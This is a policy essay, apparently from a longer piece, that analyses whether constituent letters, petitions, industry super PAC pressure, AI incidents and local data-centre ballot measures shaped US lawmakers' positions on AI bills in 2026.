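More than 3,000 signatures on the petition to the Democrats' commission came from the districts of the commission's three co-chairs, Josh Gottheimer, Valerie Foushee and Ted Lieu. That is about 1,000 per district, or one adult in 600, and roughly 17 times the national average for that petition. The organisers evidently concentrated on the people who would write the party's policy. A thousand separate emails would match a week's mail in one of the less busy offices, but a thousand names on one petition might appear as a single item in that week's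 report.

The autumn petition is at the other extreme, with two names in a district. A member can't learn anything about local opinion from so few. Those two people would have done better to write to her separately, in their own words.

### Two bills and an early recess

Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November 2026 article in Reason, it would outlaw superintelligence and AI systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is more modest. 5 Calls describes it as ensuring that AI companies can control their own technology in an emergency. A member could easily support this bill and oppose the Sanders-Casar one. Neither has become law.

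Congress was not ready to move quickly on any AI bill. *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (Boudreaux, 2026) reported in August that no federal framework had left committee in either chamber. Leaders of both parties had shown little enthusiasm for a bipartisan proposal from June because they wanted a more robust one, but they had not produced it.

McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported on 16 September that lawmakers were becoming more willing to regulate AI development. Two days later, McDaniel (2026), in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI, the House went*, reported that the House had gone home early and would not return until after the November elections. A member who had just come to support one of the bills could therefore do little for it except add her name to it. Letters that arrived in October could still have influenced what she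 said while campaigning, but the House was not holding votes then.

Her name as a cosponsor will not count for long either, because both bills expire when this Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under new numbers and collect cosponsors again. It makes sense to wait for the new bills before asking for cosponsorship, and organisers will need to rewrite their scripts.

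Congress publishes the date on which each member cosponsors a bill, which could help researchers tell whether letters persuaded members. If they did, members who received many letters should have signed on earlier than colleagues from the same party with similar voters but few letters. If a hacking incident or a warning from insiders persuaded members instead, new cosponsors should appear soon afterwards from districts of every kind. Researchers would also need to know how many messages each district received, and campaign groups already have those counts for their own supporters.

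### Why members took new positions

5 Calls and Resistbot asked people to support bills that already existed, so their campaigns can't have prompted those bills. The 5 Calls script also cites a news story from 15 September, only a day before McDaniel reported that lawmakers were more willing to act. But ControlAI's supporters had been asking for a ban on superintelligence for more than a year by then, so their letters could have contributed to that change.

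Incidents and new models fit the timing of the change better than letters do. Bullock dates the change in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in computer hacking. The change was clearest among senior Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security and had little reason to worry about letters to Congress. If the announcement changed both their positions and those of many legislators, it is a simpler explanation than letters.

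A few members have given their own reasons for their views on AI. In July, Rep. Ted Lieu said he was "still freaked out by AI" because it had accelerated much faster than he had thought possible, and added that Americans were getting fed up with a lack of action in Congress (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). He is unusual in mentioning the public, but he had signed a statement on extinction risk years earlier, so public impatience may have made the issue more urgent for him without changing his view of the danger.

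Hawley gave a different reason in March, when he called for a ban on AI chatbots for minors. He cited jury verdicts, which he took to mean that "no amount of profit justifies destroying a child's life" (Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026)). In September 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, told senators that a chatbot had encouraged him. They are suing OpenAI. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* cites such cases as one reason conservatives have become interested in AI safety. The two parents may have influenced Republicans more than thousands of signatures did, but they asked senators to worry about chatbots and children, not superintelligence.

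The election explains less about individual members' beliefs. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), so most winners have no reason to think they owe their seats to it. But Democrats will hold both chambers from January, and they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. That can greatly improve a bill's chances without anyone changing their mind.

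Letters were probably a secondary influence. They would have had the most effect on a member who was already uneasy because of the news and wondered whether her constituents had noticed it too. That effect is also the hardest to detect, because she would cite the news if asked why she acted.

### Money on the other side

AI companies can also make members think about the next election. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the AI industry, can spend unlimited amounts on elections. TechCrunch's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* reports that Nathan Leamer, who heads the super PAC's advocacy arm, supports preemption even without new federal protections for consumers, because he says courts can deal with harms under existing laws.

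In late 2025 the super PAC chose its first prominent target, Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and New York state legislator who wrote one of the first state laws on AI safety. According to an analysis cited in *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, the super PAC meant to "make an example" of him, and people working on AI policy in Washington thought this was frightening others. This evidence is third-hand and comes from unnamed people, most of whom presumably wanted stricter rules. But better evidence is hard to get, because members who stayed quiet out of fear would not say so in public.

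Such a threat can cancel out letters even if the super PAC never spends anything in a member's district. In the earlier example, twelve letters from an organised group raised the number of votes a member expected to lose by opposing an AI testing bill from 120 to 480. Suppose she also sees a 5% chance that supporting the bill would trigger an advertising campaign that would lose her 10,000 votes. Her expected loss from supporting it is then 500 votes, so voting no is slightly safer. If watching what happened to Bores raises her estimate of that chance to 10%, the expected loss doubles to 1,000, and the letters would have to raise her expected loss from opposing the bill above that to make supporting it safer.

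In 2025, the Senate voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, even though the White House and some of the world's richest companies wanted it. Senators voted together in the middle of the night, which made it hard for anyone to punish one of them. The sponsor of a bill to regulate AI is much easier to single out.

### Local votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. The industry lost almost all of them, and the news organisation Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters' complaints included electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

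For a member of Congress, these results are better evidence than letters in several ways. Only registered local voters can take part, the count includes people on both sides, and nobody has to guess what share of people with a view write in about it. The votes can also be a costly signal. Marking one more box takes someone already voting a few seconds, but a town that turns down a data centre gives up tax revenue and construction jobs, so people who accept that loss must care about something.

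The towns were not a random sample. Measures reach the ballot where people are already angry, so a member of Congress whose district had no vote can't assume her constituents would have voted the same way.

The results are also weak evidence of how voters would respond to extinction risk. By Arnold's criteria, a data centre is much more likely than extinction risk to rouse inattentive voters, because they soon notice its effects and can blame a particular council. Someone who regularly uses a chatbot can still vote against a data centre because of the noise. ControlAI does not support data centre moratoriums, because it thinks they would not deal with extinction risk.

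Even this kind of pressure doesn't produce a quick response from Congress. In September Mike Simpson, an Idaho Republican, told Semafor's Wu that the subject "ought to be debated" but that he didn't know whether the House could debate it before the end of the year. Republicans were playing down the chance of any data centre measure, although they knew voters were increasingly concerned.

### One tally for every worry about AI

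An office that logs only broad subjects may count a letter about superintelligence and a letter about an electricity bill as the same thing. If a letter names no specific legislation, "regulate AI" is the obvious label, and some campaigners tell supporters not to worry about the exact request because staff will simplify it anyway. The 5 Calls script offers both concerns as options in one call.

Suppose an office receives 60 messages about AI in a week: 40 about the cost of electricity, 12 about chatbots and children, and 8 about extinction. If the office files them all under one label, its report may list AI as one of the week's top issues, whereas extinction would not appear under a label of its own. People who worry about extinction therefore gain attention from the shared label.

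Constituents lose control over what a member of Congress does with their messages once they send them. A member who receives 60 messages about AI, for example, may look for a bill that answers them and find the Ratepayer Protection Act, which asks state regulators to consider making data centres pay their own electricity grid costs. The bill is popular, easy to explain and useful to 40 of the writers, so she can vote for it and send all 60 a reply about her work on AI. Eight of the writers wanted something else, but her office will learn this only if they write again.
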